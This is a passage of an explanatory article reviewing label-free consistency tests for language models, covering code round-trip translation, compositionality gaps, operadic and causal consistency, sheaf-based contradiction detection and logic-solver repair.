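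In the first experiment, they showed the two OpenAI models pairs of Java programs and asked whether both would always give the same output. They made most of the pairs by applying seven kinds of edit that preserve behaviour, such as replacing a "for" loop with a "while" loop, and two that usually change it, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to". The models could often judge the effect of one or two small edits. When the programs were separately written solutions to the same programming contest problem, the models were only slightly better than chance at recognising that they were equivalent.

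Some of the mistakes suggest that the models relied too much on how the code looked. In one pair, ChatGPT treated "i + 1" and "1 + i" as different. In another, an edit swapped "true" and "false" throughout, so that a variable named "isPrime" was true when the number was *not* prime. The program's output was the same as before, but ChatGPT judged the edited version wrong.

The other two experiments ran the models' code on test cases. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed on the first attempt.

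| Model and task | HumanEval-X | MathQA | MBXP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Java to Python | 83.0 | 99.2 | 69.0 | 83.7 |
| ChatGPT, Java to JavaScript | 85.8 | 99.4 | 72.1 | 85.8 |
| ChatGPT, Java to English to Java | 35.9 | 69.1 | 57.1 | 54.0 |
| Text-Davinci, Java to Python | 80.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 82.3 |
| Text-Davinci, Java to JavaScript | 79.5 | 99.1 | 64.4 | 81.0 |
| Text-Davinci, Java to English to Java | 33.0 | 75.5 | 55.2 | 54.6 |

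CodeGeeX averaged 41.6% on translation. The two general models scored about 30 points lower on the round trip through English than on direct translation. Lin, Yao and Yuan attribute the drop to information the models lost when they explained the code and rebuilt it.

The evidence for this is strongest on MathQA, where the programs just assign numbers to variables and do a calculation. Both models translated about 99% of these programs correctly but rebuilt only 69% to 76% of them from their own descriptions. In one case, Text-Davinci correctly described a program's name, its type of output and most of its operations, but wrote only that the program set eleven variables to "the specified numbers". When it turned this description back into Java, it made the numbers up.

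A benchmark that compared the description with a reference text might have given it a good score, since it was fluent and mostly accurate. The round trip showed that the description had left out something essential. This check needed test cases with the right outputs for the code, but no gold label for the description.

Much of the drop on HumanEval-X may come from rebuilt programs that failed to compile. Among Text-Davinci's most common failures, 85 programs had missing symbols or mismatched types, and only 22 ran but gave a wrong output. A rebuilt program can fail to compile because of a missing import, even if the description preserved everything important. A failed round trip also doesn't show whether the explanation or the rebuilding went wrong.

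Passing the tests doesn't prove equivalence either. One Java program checks for perfect squares by rounding the square root down and squaring the result. Text-Davinci's JavaScript translation left out the rounding. It gave the right results for 10 and 36 and failed only on the third test, 14. With only the first two tests, it would have passed.

These experiments check only whether objects map to the right objects, but a functor must also preserve the arrows between them. Yuan describes the extreme case, in which a category has no arrows except identities, so a functor is just a function between sets. Scoring each translated program separately treats translation much like such a function.

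A researcher could test the arrows by translating a Java program into Python, making a small edit to the Java program, and translating the edited version. The change in behaviour between the two Python programs should match the change between the two Java programs. Another test would compare a direct translation from Java to JavaScript with one that goes through Python. Lin, Yao and Yuan tried one chain of two functors, the round trip through English, and left longer combinations of edits and translations to future work.

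## Does a model answer a question the same way whole and in parts?

A model can answer each part of a compound question correctly and still get the whole question wrong. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap in a 2023 paper. They measured it as the share of compound questions that a model gets wrong, among those whose parts it answers correctly. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports that the original tests found this gap in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The questions were about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and each needed two pieces of knowledge.

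Newer models still have the gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick used four tasks with 100 examples each, such as giving the birth year of a book's author. They showed each model ten worked examples and asked for only the answer. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning first. DeepSeek's models had gaps of 41% without reasoning (V3) and 31% with it (R1). The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it was no smaller at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion.

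A model may also answer the whole question without working through the parts. Khandelwal and Pavlick converted the intermediate states of a small Llama 3 model into words. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared with no detectable trace of the director. The model got right answers both ways, so answering directly and answering in steps can be different processes.

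Measuring the gap requires gold labels for the whole question and its parts. Without labels, we can still check whether the model gives the same answer when it answers the question whole and in parts.

### Questions with blanks

Bottman and Richardson (2026), in *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*, describe this check using operads. Unlike an arrow in a category, an operation in an operad can have any number of inputs, including none. It always has one output. An operad O has a set O(k) of operations with k inputs for each k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a rule for plugging one operation into another. If f has k inputs and g has ℓ inputs, then f ∘ᵢ g feeds the output of g into the i-th input of f:

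∘ᵢ : O(k) × O(ℓ) → O(k + ℓ − 1).

The result has k + ℓ − 1 inputs because g fills one of f's inputs and adds ℓ of its own. Two axioms ensure that the order of assembly doesn't affect the result. If h goes into g and g goes into f, we can join either pair first. If g and h go into different inputs of f, we can insert either one first.

In the questions operad, the operations are questions with blanks. Bottman and Richardson use these three:

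- Q1: "When did World War 2 end?" (no blanks)
- Q2: "Who was President at –?" (one blank)
- Q3: "Who was –'s wife?" (one blank)

Plugging Q1 into Q2 gives "Who was President when World War 2 ended?" Plugging that into Q3 gives "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" A question can also have two blanks. To find how long the Titanic took to sink, we ask when it hit the iceberg and when it sank, then plug both times into a third question about the difference between them. Each blank can have a type, such as a time or a person, which rules out combinations that make no sense.

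An algebra over an operad consists of a set of values, here the possible answers, and, for each operation with k inputs, a function that turns k values into one. These functions must combine in the same way as the operations, so the function for f ∘ᵢ g must give the same result as running g's function and using its output as the i-th input to f's. We get a candidate for each function by filling in the blanks in a question, asking a language model and taking its answer.

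Let m(q) be the model's answer to a question q without blanks, and m(q; v) its answer when we put v in the blank. If the model obeys the composition rule, we can apply the rule twice:

m(Q3 ∘ Q2 ∘ Q1) = m(Q3; m(Q2 ∘ Q1)) = m(Q3; m(Q2; m(Q1))).

The left side is the model's direct answer about the First Lady. On the right side, the model gives the date, then who was President then, then his wife. If the two answers differ, at least one of the equalities is false and the model has broken the rule.

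A tree of questions is a plan for answering a compound question. Each answer fills a blank in the next question, and the question at the root gives the final answer. We can merge any of the neighbouring questions before asking them, which Bottman and Richardson call a partial collapse. A tree of n questions has n − 1 joins, and we can merge or not merge at each one, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to ask it. For the First Lady there are four:

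| What we ask | Answer from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|
| Q1, then Q2, then Q3 | Bess Truman |
| "Who was President when World War 2 ended?", then Q3 | Bess Truman |
| Q1, then Q2 and Q3 merged: "Who was First Lady at –?" | Bess Truman |
| "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" | Eleanor Roosevelt |

A model is operadically consistent on a tree if all of these answers agree. Llama 3 8B is not consistent on this tree. Its direct answer is wrong, because Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, before the war ended. The four answers also help locate the problem, since the model could merge either pair of neighbouring questions without changing its answer and went wrong only when it had to answer the whole question at once.

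The test is fair only if the steps preserve the meaning of the whole question. If the model answers Q1 with just "1945", Q2 has two right answers, since Roosevelt and Truman were both President that year. "First Lady" and "the President's wife" don't always mean the same person either. James Buchanan, for example, never married, and his niece Harriet Lane acted as First Lady.

### Testing two routes

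Bottman and Richardson worked with Yinhong Liu on the experiments in *Operadic consistency* (June 2026). They tested twelve models that don't reason at length before answering. These ranged from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, and included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers took 403 to 625 questions from each of four datasets, using only questions that people had already split into two steps. HotpotQA has trivia questions, which the models had to answer from memory. MuSiQue and DROP questions come with a passage to read, and most DROP answers are numbers. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions.

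Each test took three calls to the model at temperature zero. The first asked the whole question, the second asked the first step, and the third put the resulting answer into the second step. The researchers scored how well the direct and stepwise answers agreed from 0 to 1, and counted 0.5 or more as a match. They then graded the direct answer against the gold label. Four examples from Llama 3.3 70B show the possible outcomes:

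| Question, shortened | Direct answer | First step | Stepwise answer | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour where *Ninja Warrior* was filmed in Australia | Sydney Harbour | Cockatoo Island | Sydney Harbour | Sydney Harbour |
| Number of players in the game based on the show that includes "Steven the Sword Fighter" | Four characters | Sixteenth episode | No multiplayer | seven |
| Rainiest place in the state where Sandy High School is | Coastal mountains | Oregon | Coastal mountains | the Coast Range |
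| Mythology of the city where Eutychides was born | Greek mythology | Sicyon | Corinthia | Greek mythology |

In the first two cases, agreement was a good guide to whether the direct answer was right. In the third, the answers agreed but didn't match the label. In the last, the direct answer was right, but the answers disagreed because the person who split the question had made the second step too vague. It asked only what Sicyon was "a part of", and the model named a region.

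The researchers calculated the share of matches for each model on each dataset, then measured how closely this share tracked accuracy across the models. They compared the share with several other signals of confidence. For the main one, based on majority-vote self-consistency, they sampled ten answers with step-by-step reasoning and measured how often pairs of them agreed. Semantic entropy groups the ten answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. It falls as confidence rises, so the table reverses its sign. For self-assessment, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

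| Correlation with accuracy | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operadic consistency | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Semantic entropy (reversed) | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Self-assessment (nine models) | 0.02 | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.21 |

Operadic consistency was the only signal that correlated strongly with accuracy on all four datasets, though sampling agreement did just as well on two of them. This finding is narrower than the claim in Bottman and Richardson's abstract listed by ICML, which seems to be earlier. That abstract reports results for eight models and describes operadic consistency, but not sampling agreement, as strongly correlated with accuracy.

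This correlation is strong enough to estimate a new model's accuracy. The researchers fitted a straight line to eleven models, used it to predict the twelfth's accuracy from its agreement rate, and repeated this for every model. The predictions were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.6 for predictions from sampling agreement. The largest error was 13.1 points, on DROP. The method can estimate a new model's accuracy without gold labels for that model, but it requires them for the other eleven on the same dataset.

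Agreement can also help decide which individual answers to trust. One measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 with guessing. Adding operadic consistency to the agreement among three samples raised this chance by 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the dataset. If a system answered only the questions it was most confident about, its accuracy would rise by about nine points, averaged over every possible cut-off.

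The researchers call this an equal-cost comparison because each signal takes three calls. But the combined method uses both signals, so it takes six. Even if we count the direct answer as one of the baseline's calls, the comparison is six calls against four. Operadic consistency still helped when added to ten samples, though by less, so the extra calls probably don't explain the whole gain.

### Models that reason before answering

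The researchers also tested five reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.1, Cogito v2.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. They used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of people to split the questions. It read each model's reasoning and picked out the first sub-question, its answer and the follow-up. The researchers dropped the cases with no clear sub-question, typically 5% to 15%. This left 1,878 answers to questions from MuSiQue, StrategyQA, DROP and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems).

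One question was who the female star of *Gone with the Wind* was married to. Cogito v2.1 correctly identified her as Vivien Leigh in its reasoning, but answered "Clark Gable", her co-star. When asked who Leigh was married to, it named both of her husbands, including Laurence Olivier, the gold answer. The disagreement between the two answers rightly signalled that the direct answer was doubtful.

For these models, agreement among three samples predicted right answers better on its own than operadic consistency did, scoring 0.174 against 0.128 on a scale where 0 means no predictive value. Together they scored 0.226, so operadic consistency added information that agreement among samples did not provide. The two had a correlation of only 0.39.

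Adding operadic consistency to three samples improved the ranking of answers on all four datasets, by 0.05 to 0.13 on the same measure as before. With ten samples, the gains were smaller, and on StrategyQA and DROP they could have been due to chance.

The two routes weren't fully independent here. According to an appendix, the answer to the first step came from the model's original reasoning, so a mistake in that step could lead both routes to the same wrong answer.

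### Why agreement follows accuracy

Two right answers to the same question have to match, which is enough to create a correlation between agreement and accuracy. Suppose a model's direct answers are right with probability a and its stepwise answers with probability b. Then

agreement = P(both right) + P(both wrong, with the same answer),

and the first term is at least a + b − 1. If both routes are 90% accurate, they must agree at least 80% of the time. If both are 30% accurate and never make the same mistake, they can agree at most 30% of the time. So a more accurate model will usually agree with itself more often, whatever process it uses to answer.

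This can't be the whole explanation, because two correct samples also have to match, yet sampling agreement had much weaker correlations on two of the datasets. The researchers point out that a model can confidently give the same wrong answer every time. Asking the question in parts may be useful because the model is less likely to make the same mistake both ways.

However, the comparison with sampling also favours operadic consistency because that measure always includes the answer being graded. The researchers graded the ordinary models' direct answers, given without reasoning, but the main sampling measure left those out and compared reasoned answers with each other. A better control would check the direct answer against one the model reached by reasoning freely, without a supplied split. None of the sampling baselines did this, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from splitting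 the question and how much from any second way of answering it.

The researchers also ran a version in which the model sampled short, direct answers. On a scale of predictive value like the one above, this sampling did about as well as operadic consistency on StrategyQA (0.183 against 0.180) and better on DROP (0.152 against 0.089). Operadic consistency did better on HotpotQA (0.179 against 0.141) and MuSiQue (0.199 against 0.093). So for individual questions, its advantage over sampling is less uniform than the correlations across models suggest.

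They also checked whether operadic consistency merely detects unstable answers to the second step, by sampling that step ten times and measuring the agreement among the answers. This agreement added nothing useful to the other signals, while operadic consistency remained a strong predictor, so instability in the second step is not a good explanation for the result.

Twelve models is a small sample for comparing correlations. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.94 is compatible with a true value between about 0.79 and 0.98, and one of 0.43 with a true value between about −0.19 and 0.80. The models also aren't independent, since three are Llama models and two are Qwen models. The evidence for individual questions is stronger, because it covers about 24,600 answers.

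The results may also not apply to harder questions or stronger models. Every test used a chain of two questions, and a person or system had to work out the split first. The researchers say they didn't test the largest commercial systems, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three now have successors.

### When are two answers the same?

A consistency test needs a rule for deciding whether two answers match, and the rule can change the result. For HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the researchers used word overlap. After removing punctuation and words such as "the", they calculated

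overlap = 2 × (words in common) / (total words in both answers).

"Coastal mountains" and "the Coast Range" share no words, so they score zero, although a person might accept them as the same place. "8-yard TD pass" and "3-yard TD pass" share two of their three words and score 0.67, which counts as a match even though the numbers differ.

For DROP, the researchers compared only the numbers whenever both answers contained one, so that "2" and "two months" would match. This rule fixes the touchdown example, but it would also treat "8 yards" and "8 touchdowns" as the same answer. The correlation with accuracy on DROP was 0.86 with this rule, 0.67 with word overlap alone, and 0.37 with the dataset's standard scorer, which distinguishes "five" from "5". With only twelve models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

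The researchers argue that the scorer should compare the kind of thing the question asks for, because a stricter scorer partly measures how models format their answers. This is a good reason to prefer their rule, but the result still depends on it. As a further check, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge both correctness and agreement. The relationship held on every dataset, with correlations of 0.97 on HotpotQA and 0.88 on MuSiQue, though it was weaker on StrategyQA (0.69) and DROP (0.72).

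Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested whether models could predict their own output. They made the test multiple choice so that they only had to compare letters, but a model that wrote "notable people whose" when the matching option was "notable figures whose" would have counted as wrong. They therefore treat their consistency rates as lower bounds. Multiple choice also gives the model a short list of possible answers, unlike an open question.

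### What does the operad add?

For a chain of two questions, testing operadic consistency means asking the question whole, asking it in two steps, and comparing the answers. This doesn't require operads, and Chen and colleagues defined a very similar test in 2023 without using them.

Their formal definition differs in one respect, since it requires knowing whether the model's first step is right. Suppose a model answers that 2 × 3 is 7 and that 7 + 4 is 11. If it also answers 11 when asked for 2 × 3 + 4, it is operadically consistent because the two routes agree, but Chen and colleagues would count it as inconsistent because the first step is wrong. If it instead answers 10 to the whole question, it is operadically inconsistent, but Chen and colleagues would leave the case out.

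Bottman and Richardson argue that operads are the natural mathematical setting for splitting questions. An operad separates how questions fit together from the answers any particular model gives. This provides a way to define a well-formed split, compare different splits, and study how errors spread from one step to the next. They also say they got the idea for the consistency test from this framework.

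The framework would be more useful for larger trees. A tree of ten questions has 512 partial collapses, and the operad specifies which ones must agree. The framework also handles questions with several blanks, like the one about the Titanic. Checking the type of each answer could catch some mistakes before the final answer. In the example about Steven the Sword Fighter, the first answer should have been a show, but the model replied "Sixteenth episode".

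Bottman and Richardson also suggest attaching other information to the same tree, such as confidence levels, evidence or costs. They hope to use cohomology, a mathematical tool for studying obstructions, to distinguish inconsistencies that are easy to correct from deeper failures. These are proposals for future work. The published experiments used only two-step chains without types, where the operad makes no difference to the calculation.

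### More than two routes

A causal question can have several routes to its answer, and they must agree. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) used a puzzle about a party where each guest is happy if they get enough candies or if certain other guests are happy. Xinyu's mood can affect Yasmin's only through Celine's and then Daphne's.

They measured each influence as the probability that one guest's happiness is both necessary and sufficient for another's. In other words, it is the chance that the second guest would be happy if the first were, and unhappy if the first weren't. Under the conditions of the puzzle, these probabilities multiply along the chain. If X, C, D and Y stand for Xinyu, Celine, Daphne and Yasmin, then

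P(X→Y) = P(X→C) × P(C→Y) = P(X→D) × P(D→Y) = P(X→C) × P(C→D) × P(D→Y).

The researchers asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether Celine would be happy if Xinyu were happy regardless of the candies. They calculated probabilities from the answers and did the multiplication themselves. They counted a model's reasoning about a quantity as valid if at least 90% of 1,000 estimates were within 10% of the true value. They counted the products as consistent if the same share were within 10% of the model's own direct estimate.

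A model that doubled all of Xinyu's effects but got the other effects right would be consistent but not valid, because every route from Xinyu to Yasmin would give twice the true value.

Of seven models from 2023 and 2024, only OpenAI's o1 was both valid and consistent. Given worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o produced estimates for the products that were valid more than 95% of the time on average, but none of its direct estimates of Xinyu's effect on Yasmin were valid. As with the First Lady question, working through the parts gave the right result, but asking the whole question directly did not. The experiment used a single puzzle, which Maasch and colleagues present as a demonstration of the method, not a benchmark.

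### Missing facts or failed composition?

When a model answers a question differently whole and in parts, it may have combined the facts badly, or it may not have known them reliably. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, try to separate these causes with two checks. The model must first get every fact right when asked about it in several wordings, then answer each sub-question correctly on its own. If it passes both and still gets the compound question wrong, they count the error as a failure of composition.

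They applied the method to 390 questions about the dates of historical events. The simplest questions asked which of two events, more than 50 years apart, came first. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were about equally accurate on the individual facts, but differed in how often they failed to combine them.

| Model | Stable facts | Questions that passed both checks | Composition failures |
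|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 17 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DeepHermes-3 | 88.0% | 19 | 9 (47%) |

The high failure rate for DeepHermes-3 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two Qwen models could be. A model that failed 16% of the time would still have no failures on 17 questions about one time in twenty. The three models also passed the checks on different numbers of questions, so they weren't compared on exactly the same set.

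Models failed more often on questions with more facts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 12% of questions with two facts, 70% with four and 81% with eight. But the questions with more facts also involved different tasks, such as putting all the events in order. Among questions with four facts, Qwen3-8B failed on 38.5% of one kind and 92.9% of another, so the number of facts explains only part of the difficulty.

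Many of these failures disappeared when reasoning was turned on. Qwen3-8B failed on 19% to 29% of questions with four to eight facts when it reasoned, compared with 57% to 92% when it didn't. This fits the smaller compositionality gaps that Khandelwal and Pavlick found in reasoning models. A model that fails to combine facts in a short answer may therefore still be able to combine them when it reasons first.

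The type of training also affected the failure rate. Yu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same questions in different ways. On questions with four facts, the original model failed 69.8% of the time. Rewarding correct final answers reduced the failure rate to 24.5%, while training the model to imitate worked reasoning raised it to 76.9%. The improvement carried over only weakly to questions with more facts than the training questions had.

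Even with both checks, some apparent failures were false alarms. Yu and colleagues reviewed all 251 apparent composition failures and attributed 70 (28%) to scoring or formatting problems in answers whose reasoning was largely correct.

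## Can answers agree in pairs and still not fit together?

Suppose we ask a model about three people who each played on one of two teams. It answers that Ann and Ben were on different teams, that Ben and Cy were on different teams, and that Cy and Ann were on different teams. Any two of these answers can be true together, but all three can't. If neither Ann nor Cy was on Ben's team, they were both on the other team, which contradicts the third answer.

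These answers are locally consistent, because small groups of them can be true together, but they aren't globally consistent, because they can't all be true. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the same example in logical notation and proves a general version. In that version there are N people and N − 1 teams, and a statement for every pair of people says that they were on different teams. Any two of the statements are compatible, but there aren't enough teams for all of them to be true.

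Checking larger groups of statements may not help. With four people and three teams, there are six such statements, and any five can be true together, since we can put the two people from the missing statement on the same team. A tester could check every set of two to five statements and still miss the contradiction among all six.

He and colleagues also describe a ring of statements, each linking one person to the next, with the last person linked back to the first. If there are two teams and each statement is either "same team" or "different teams", the ring is consistent exactly when the number of "different" statements is even. Changing any one answer therefore changes whether the ring is consistent. In an inconsistent ring of 50 statements, any 49 can be true together.

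### Gluing local answers together

A sheaf is a mathematical structure that describes how information about overlapping pieces combines into information about the whole. In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) compare this to cutting up several copies of a picture in different ways. We can glue fragments from different copies together if they match where they overlap.

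In the team example, each statement is a piece. If we call the teams red and blue, the statement about Ann and Ben allows two possibilities: "Ann red, Ben blue" and "Ann blue, Ben red". Each possibility is a section over that piece. The statement about Ben and Cy also has two sections, and the two pieces overlap at Ben. To restrict a section to the overlap, we keep Ben's team and ignore the other person's. "Ann red, Ben blue" and "Ben blue, Cy red" match on the overlap, so we can glue them.

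A global section gives everyone a team and restricts to an allowed section on every piece. In a sheaf, sections that match on all the overlaps glue into exactly one global section. The team example has no global section because no choice of sections matches on all the overlaps. If Ann was on the red team, Ben was on the blue team and Cy was on the red team, so the third statement puts Ann on the blue team.

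Cohomology is a way of calculating what prevents the gluing. Write 0 for red and 1 for blue, and count so that 1 + 1 = 0. If a, b and c are the three people's teams, the statements require

a + b = 1, b + c = 1, c + a = 1.

Each letter appears twice on the left, so the left sides add up to 0. The right sides add up to 1, so no choice of teams works. If we write 0 for "same team" and 1 for "different teams", there are eight possible sets of answers about the three pairs. Only the four that add up to 0 are consistent. The consistent and inconsistent sets correspond to the two elements of the first cohomology group, and the nonzero element is the obstruction to gluing. It shows that the loop contains a contradiction, but not which statement is wrong, since changing any one of the three would remove the contradiction.

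With three teams, this sum isn't enough to check whether the answers fit together, because knowing Ann's team and that Ben was on a different one no longer determines Ben's team. A sheaf can still describe the problem, but solving it takes more work.

The same mathematics applies to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of three bars that seem to join at right angles. Each corner could exist as a solid object, but the three corners can't join to form the triangle in the drawing.

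### Rating pairs of claims

Huntsman and colleagues proposed in January 2024 that a language model could judge claims locally and that sheaves could combine its judgements across a large body of text, such as a country's laws, but they tested only the local judgements.

The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 pairs of claims and asked them to rate the consistency of each pair from 0 (inconsistent) to 10 (consistent). The models had to assume the first claim was true, explain how the two claims were related, and then give the rating. Each model rated each pair 100 times. The researchers found the ratings encouraging, based on inspecting them and spot-checking the explanations.

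ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes gave a 0 to the pair "The theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "The earth is flat". Huntsman and colleagues attribute this to faulty logic, since the claims are unrelated. But their instructions conflict on this pair, because they told the model to rate unrelated claims 10 and also to give a 0 when one claim is true and the other false.

Huntsman and colleagues then tried three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two can be true together, but all three can't. The models sometimes rated the first and third claims lower, and the researchers conclude that this makes the contradiction detectable.

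That conclusion doesn't follow, because no prompt contained all three claims. If we changed the second claim to "the earth has a red sky", the contradiction would disappear, but the models would still get the same prompt for the first and third claims, so we can't tell from the rating of that pair whether the full set is consistent. Using a sheaf to combine the ratings wouldn't recover the missing information. We would need to know which situations each claim allows, as we did with the teams.

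Huntsman and colleagues' other example of a sheaf does contain this information. Its pieces are the clauses of a logical formula, and the sections of each clause are the ways of making that clause true. Clauses overlap where they share variables, and a global section is a way of making the whole formula true.

They also suggest measuring partial disagreement with a "consistency radius". A small radius could be due to noise in the model's ratings, while a large one would indicate a contradiction that can't be resolved. They didn't calculate a radius for any set of claims.

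### Sheaf methods before and since

In *A Sheaf Model of Contradictions and Disagreements* (2018), Zadrozny and Garbayo had already used sheaves to represent conflicting texts. They left cohomology for later work and doubted whether their model would improve standard measures of text understanding. *Sheaves as a Framework for Understanding and Interpreting Model Fit* (2021) calculates local and global inconsistency for statistical models, using a toy example about researchers' average number of publications.

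Two later proposals are also formal sketches. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) suggests, as future work, finding contradictions between documents by treating each document as a piece of a larger space. Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, describe a "mathematical blueprint" for systems that retrieve facts for a language model. They use a sheaf to score each set of retrieved facts. The score is zero when the numerical representations of the facts match on every overlap. They treat a zero score as evidence that the representations are coherent, not as proof that the facts are true.

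*Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026) uses failed gluing as a score on a benchmark. But the benchmark tests detection of shifts in scientific theory, not contradictory answers, and the score also counts other problems, such as a poor fit to the data within one context. No published experiment appears to have tested Huntsman and colleagues' full proposal.

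### How the number of checks grows

Fifty-one items, such as the states in Lin and colleagues' test, form 2,550 ordered pairs and 20,825 triples. Checking every subset takes far more work, because n statements have 2ⁿ subsets, which is over a billion for 30 statements. Counting each pair of the 51 items once gives 1,275 comparisons, which have about 10³⁸⁴ subsets.

We don't have to check every subset, but there may be no fast alternative. Deciding whether a set of logical statements can all be true together is NP-complete in general. We can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. Describing the statements with a sheaf doesn't avoid this, because finding a global section is the same problem.

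One option is to restrict the relations that the test covers. With two teams, we can put one person on the red team, follow the statements from person to person, and see whether anyone ends up on both teams. This takes one pass through the statements, but with three teams the same check is NP-complete. Checking "before" and "after" answers for a loop is fast, although finding the fewest answers to change to remove every loop is the much harder feedback arc set problem. A restricted test also misses contradictions with anything outside its chosen relations. For example, a model could order people consistently by birth but give birth dates elsewhere that contradict that order.

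Another option is to check a random sample, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested at most 1,000 random sets of items for loops. Sampling gives a good estimate of how common contradictions are, but can easily miss a rare one. If only one of the 20,825 triples were contradictory, a sample of 1,000 would have a 4.8% chance of including it.

Larger samples have a similar problem. Suppose three of 30 claims are contradictory only when taken together. A random half of the claims includes all three about 11% of the time. If the contradiction is a ring of ten claims, a random half includes all ten only about once in 10,000 draws.

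Researchers can usually check only part of a very large collection. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces CLAIRE, a system that searches for contradictions anywhere in the encyclopedia. After checking its results by hand, the researchers estimated that about 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another statement there. They also used CLAIRE to build a test set of 955 facts, of which 34.7% were inconsistent. That much higher rate is not a good estimate for Wikipedia as a whole.

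### Using a logic solver

Salla and colleagues translated models' answers into formulas for a logic solver. They tested this method on 390 "case files", each a set of premises about a situation such as scheduling or access control. The models answered related questions in bundles of about five, saying whether each statement followed from the premises, contradicted them, or was unknown.

If the combined formula can't be true, the solver returns an unsat core, a group of answers that can't all be true given the premises. The model then tries to revise the conflicting answers. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1.

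| Method | Answers right | Consistent bundles | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote of 20 samples | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

For the other four models in this experiment, checking and repair raised the share of consistent bundles from about half to around 90%. Majority voting produced slightly more correct answers but left many more bundles inconsistent.

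Some of this improvement is automatic, because if two attempts at repair fail, the system replaces the conflicting answer with "unknown", which can't contradict anything. But Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers changed by less than one percentage point, so these replacements probably don't explain most of the gain.

A bundle also counts as inconsistent if a single answer conflicts with the premises, because the formula includes them. Some of the 44% of bundles that failed at first may therefore contain a mistake but no conflict between answers.

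The solver's verdict depends on a correct translation. In a manual check, 91% to 95% of the translations were right, depending on the type of case. If each answer has a 93% chance of being translated correctly and errors are independent, about 30% of five-question bundles contain at least one error. Salla and colleagues report that every faulty translation in their check led to an "unknown" answer instead of a false verdict. This is surprising because one of the mistakes they list, confusing a statement with its opposite, would still produce a valid formula. The solver can also exceed its time limit, which they set at 30 seconds per question.

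According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), BeliefBank, a system from 2021, stored a model's answers and used a solver to flip those that clashed strongly with the others. Its constraints can have different weights, so the solver searches for the best compromise when it can't satisfy them all. Someone still has to supply the constraints.

### Judging a whole set at once

Another way to avoid translation is to ask a model whether all the statements can be true together. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, trained a small language model to do this. The model gives each set of statements a single number, called the energy, which should be lower for consistent sets.

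One of their examples has three statements: the train arrives at either 8 or 9, it doesn't arrive at 8, and it doesn't arrive at 9. A test of pairs would miss this contradiction. They report that their model detected inconsistencies better than GPT-4o, though theirs was trained on thousands of sets built for this task.

They also create training data by combining two consistent sets and labeling the result consistent, on the assumption that the sets are about different things. This assumption fails if one set describes a desk as brown and the other describes the same desk as pink. A global test needs to check whether two consistent sets remain consistent when combined.

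Finding the source of a contradiction is harder than noticing the contradiction. He et al. asked models to find the largest consistent subset in groups of roughly 30 claims, and the models often removed far more claims than necessary. The researchers compared this approach with QXR, a method that repeatedly finds a small set of contradictory claims and removes one.

QXR looks for a minimal contradictory subset, meaning a set of claims that can't all be true but becomes consistent if we remove any one of them. Suppose we add "Dee was on Ann's team" to the three contradictory statements about Ann, Ben and Cy. The search works like this:

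1. Split the four statements into two halves: Ann-Ben and Ben-Cy in one, Cy-Ann and Dee-Ann in the other. Each half is consistent, so the contradiction must cross between them.
2. Keep the second half fixed and try to shrink the first. Removing either statement makes the set consistent, so both are necessary.
3. Keep those two fixed and try to shrink the second half. The contradiction needs Cy-Ann but not Dee-Ann.

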